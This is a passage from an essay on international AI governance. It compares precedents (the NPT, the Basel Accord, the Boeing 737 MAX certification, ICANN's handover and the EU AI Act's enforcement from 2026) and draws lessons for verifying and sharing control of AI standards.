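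The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, but it has lasted more than half a century. It has 191 members, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. It has probably lasted because most members gain something from it whatever the great powers do. Egypt, for example, is safer if Libya has no bomb. Countries would be less willing to accept an AI treaty that let American and Chinese laboratories keep frontier models and forbade everyone else to build them, because they want those models for hospitals and factories as well as armies.

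### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive, so if one country demands more capital than others, its banks may lose business to foreign ones.

After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in the 1980s, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks complained about Japanese competitors, which held less capital and had won more than a third of international lending. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common capital standard. They could apply it to foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London, and few large banks could afford to leave both. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from a dozen rich countries, adopted a similar rule known as the Basel Accord.

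The accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted for risk. Loans to ordinary companies counted in full, home mortgages at half their value and the government debt of most rich countries at zero. A bank with $100 million in company loans needed $8 million of capital, while one with $100 million in mortgages needed $4 million. The weights were so crude that a loan to a failing airline needed as much capital as a loan to a profitable one, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital.

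Scholars disagree about whose interests the accord served. Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that regulators had come to share a view of the dangers to the banking system, and that American and British leadership turned that view into a rule. Oatley and Nabors (1998) conclude in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the American proposal came more from domestic politics than from any failure of international markets. Politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about the debt crisis without handicapping American banks, and the accord passed part of the cost to foreigners. In their account, the other countries agreed only after Washington had used its market power to remove the status quo as an option.

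Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old rules are worth 5 to Japan's banks, the accord is worth 3, and exclusion from New York and London is worth 0. Once the old rules are no longer available, Japan signs, because 3 is better than 0. An observer who saw only the signature might think the accord had made Japan's banks better off, when they had gone from 5 to 3.

Kapstein could still be right that the accord made the system safer, since selfish politicians can produce a useful rule and Japanese depositors also benefit from sound banks. But the global banking crisis of 2008 is a reason not to give the early standards too much credit.

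More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the accord, although most had no seat on the Basel Committee and it cannot legally bind anyone. Large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil joined the committee only in 2009. Lall (2014) describes "intense distributional battles" over the accord's two later versions among large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks in emerging markets. The United States applied the second version late and required it only of its largest banks. Members now review one another's rules, and even leading members can get a poor rating, though it carries no penalty. In 2014 the reviewers rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" and America's "largely compliant".

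The accord is the most encouraging precedent for American primacy in setting AI standards. The United States and Britain could agree on a hacking test, require it of every model sold in their markets, and expect many other governments to copy it. The precedent also gives those governments a reason to examine which country's companies would pass the test most easily.

### Aircraft certification

For decades most countries relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge whether an American aircraft was safe. Foreign regulators usually reviewed its work instead of repeating it, which saved years of testing. The FAA's long record gave them good reason to trust it.

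The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. According to Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019), many 737 MAX pilots did not know the system existed until one of the aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. All 189 people on board died. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

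China grounded the aircraft the next day, before any other country, as Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019) records. The main decisions followed within three days of the crash:

| March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 11th | China, then Indonesia and Mongolia, ground the aircraft. The FAA affirms that it is airworthy. |
| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU ban it. |
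| 13th | Canada bans it, followed within hours by the United States. |

China had the most to lose from grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, with 93 of the aircraft on PaxEx.Aero's (2019) running list. Australia and Malaysia had none, so their bans applied to foreign airlines. The FAA first said there was "no basis" for a grounding, then changed its mind because of "new evidence" from the crash site, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). In its defence, the FAA was waiting for data, while other countries acted on the resemblance between two crashes. But those countries guessed correctly, and more people could have died while the FAA waited.

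Foreign regulators no longer simply accepted the FAA's judgment. Nine of them, including China's, Indonesia's and the EU's, joined American experts on a panel that examined the certification and found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough. After the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, the EU and Canada completed their own reviews and added conditions before allowing it back in January 2021. China waited until December 2021. Congress also tightened the rules under which Boeing employees had done certification work for the FAA.

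Other countries could correct the leader because they still had engineers, the legal power to close their airspace, and evidence of their own. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, so Ethiopia had the flight recorders, and it sent them to France rather than the United States for analysis. Australia was in a much weaker position after the Medicare intrusion because the best evidence of what the agent had done was in OpenAI's logs.

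Foreign regulators also missed the fault in the Boeing 737 MAX. The EU accepted the aircraft in 2017, and regulators everywhere let it keep flying after the first crash. Independent checks limited the damage from a bad American judgement only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

### Internet names

When someone in Nairobi types an address ending in .ke, their computer has to locate the servers that handle Kenyan names. It gets this information, directly or through another computer, from the root zone, a short master file that lists the servers for .ke, .com and every other ending. Whoever edits that file could in principle make a country's addresses unreachable for most of the world.

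From 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, managed the internet's domain name system under agreements with the US Commerce Department. If Kenya wanted to move its .ke domain to new servers, ICANN checked the request, Commerce authorised the change, and the American company Verisign edited the master file of top-level domains.

In 2005, ICANN postponed its decision on a planned .xxx domain for pornography after the Commerce Department passed on complaints, although American and ICANN officials called the government's role symbolic. Network operators could have refused at any time by using a different master file. Hardly any did, because the same address might then lead to different places in different countries. Foreign governments objected mainly to what Washington had the power to do, and Pettit objects to a kindly master for the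 same reason.

In March 2014, months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had damaged trust in the United States, the US government announced that it would give up its role overseeing the internet's domain name system. It refused to hand the system to another government or an intergovernmental body. Companies, engineers, campaigners and governments drafted a replacement together, and the US contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016) explains that an affiliate of ICANN now does the work that contract covered, and that Verisign edits the root zone file under a contract with ICANN. The groups that use the system gained the power to remove ICANN's directors.

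Critics, including members of Congress, had called the handover a giveaway that could let authoritarian governments take control. *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (Strickling, 2016) notes that four American states sued to stop it, but a federal court in Texas turned them down just before it took effect. The feared takeover has not happened. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to withdraw Russia's .ru domain, and ICANN refused because its job was to keep the system running for everyone. ICANN is still subject to American law, so the United States has kept some influence.

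The IANA handover is the clearest case of a leader giving up a standard without damaging it. It was also an easy case, because the US government had supported privatisation since 1998 and gave up no weapon and little money. The Benton Institute's *Update on the IANA Transition* reproduces the government's claim that three administrations had backed the policy. The government would find it much harder to share control over advanced chips.

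### The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through the market. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) gives five conditions for this to happen. The EU must have a large market, the expertise to regulate it and the will to set strict rules. The rules must concern something that companies cannot easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers. And it must be cheaper for a company to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions. The rules can then also spread through legislation when other governments copy them, often because their own exporters already follow them.

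Some of the AI Act's rules meet the last condition and others don't. If a developer trains one model for the whole world, a safety measure built into the training, such as one that makes the model less able to design viruses, applies to users outside Europe too. But the developer can easily label AI-written text only for European users. It can also release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all. By this reasoning, the Act's rules on frontier models should spread further than its rules on labels and chatbots.

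The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose the fines described earlier. It can also restrict a model's sale, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Some requests concerned security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

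By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many safety incidents they had had, where the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further if the answers are inadequate, up to removing models from the market. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office.

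The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Governments that copied the original timetable would have had their rules take effect before the EU's. The same amendments also tightened the Act by banning systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

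Companies can refuse the rules by leaving the European market, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Kenya can do neither, although it may benefit from the rules. The American government also puts pressure on the EU. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

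Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The EU builds few frontier models and draws its influence from its customers, which counts against the American claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. But signing is weak evidence that a company has changed its behaviour, and nobody yet knows whether the EU would block a leading American model if the US threatened tariffs.

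### What carries over to AI

| Case | What gave it force | Who could refuse | Who could check the leader | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The American monopoly, which was not enough | The Soviet Union, by veto | Nobody | The Soviet bomb of 1949 |
| NPT | Consent, security and access to civilian technology | States that stayed out or withdrew | Members can criticise the five but not compel them | Still in force, but reviews keep failing |
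| Basel | Access to New York and London | In law anyone; in practice few large banks | At first only other rich countries | Two new versions and a wider membership |
| FAA certification | A good record and the cost of repeating its work | Any state, over its own airspace | Regulators with their own engineers | Two crashes, then separate reviews |
| Internet names | The need for one shared master file | Network operators, at the risk of a split | Few outsiders before 2016 | The United States gave up its role |
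| EU AI Act | Access to European customers | Companies willing to leave | EU courts | Delays, then enforcement from 2026 |

The clearest lesson for AI from aviation is that countries can rely on a leader's tests and still protect themselves if they keep enough experts to notice a mistake and the legal power to act on it. Brazil, for example, could accept most American assessments of AI models and keep a small team to test the models its hospitals use. Countries without such a team are the most likely to need the American assessments, which is an argument for training testers abroad as well as selling models there.

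Any agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem with stages as the Baruch Plan. If Chinese laboratories had to open to inspection before American ones did, Beijing would suspect that Washington would learn what it could and then leave the agreement. The two countries could instead each open one laboratory on the same day, then a second, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. As with Basel, a government may sign because refusing has become too expensive, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

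Some of these lessons require more time than AI regulators would have. Supervisors took five years to negotiate the second Basel standard, and US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. In 2026 OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month after GPT-6 Astra. A foreign regulator that took 20 months to review a model would probably finish after the developer had replaced it. Regulators would have to check a company's methods and security continuously and keep tests of individual models short.

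AI models are also harder to control than aircraft or plutonium because they can be copied. A regulator can ground an aircraft because each one is a single physical object, and the IAEA can notice missing plutonium because theft reduces the stock. Someone who copies a model's parameters leaves the original untouched, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. Regulators also cannot withdraw an open-weight model from use once people have downloaded it.

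Zaidi and Dafoe write that AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, whose tests other countries can detect from outside. They add that extra warheads bring little advantage once a country is sure it can retaliate, whereas nobody has found a comparable point for AI. An AI agreement that froze the present ranking, as the NPT did for nuclear weapons, would therefore give countries that are behind a stronger reason to cheat.

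Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. But a limit on chips would need regular revision, unlike a limit on plutonium, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of chips.
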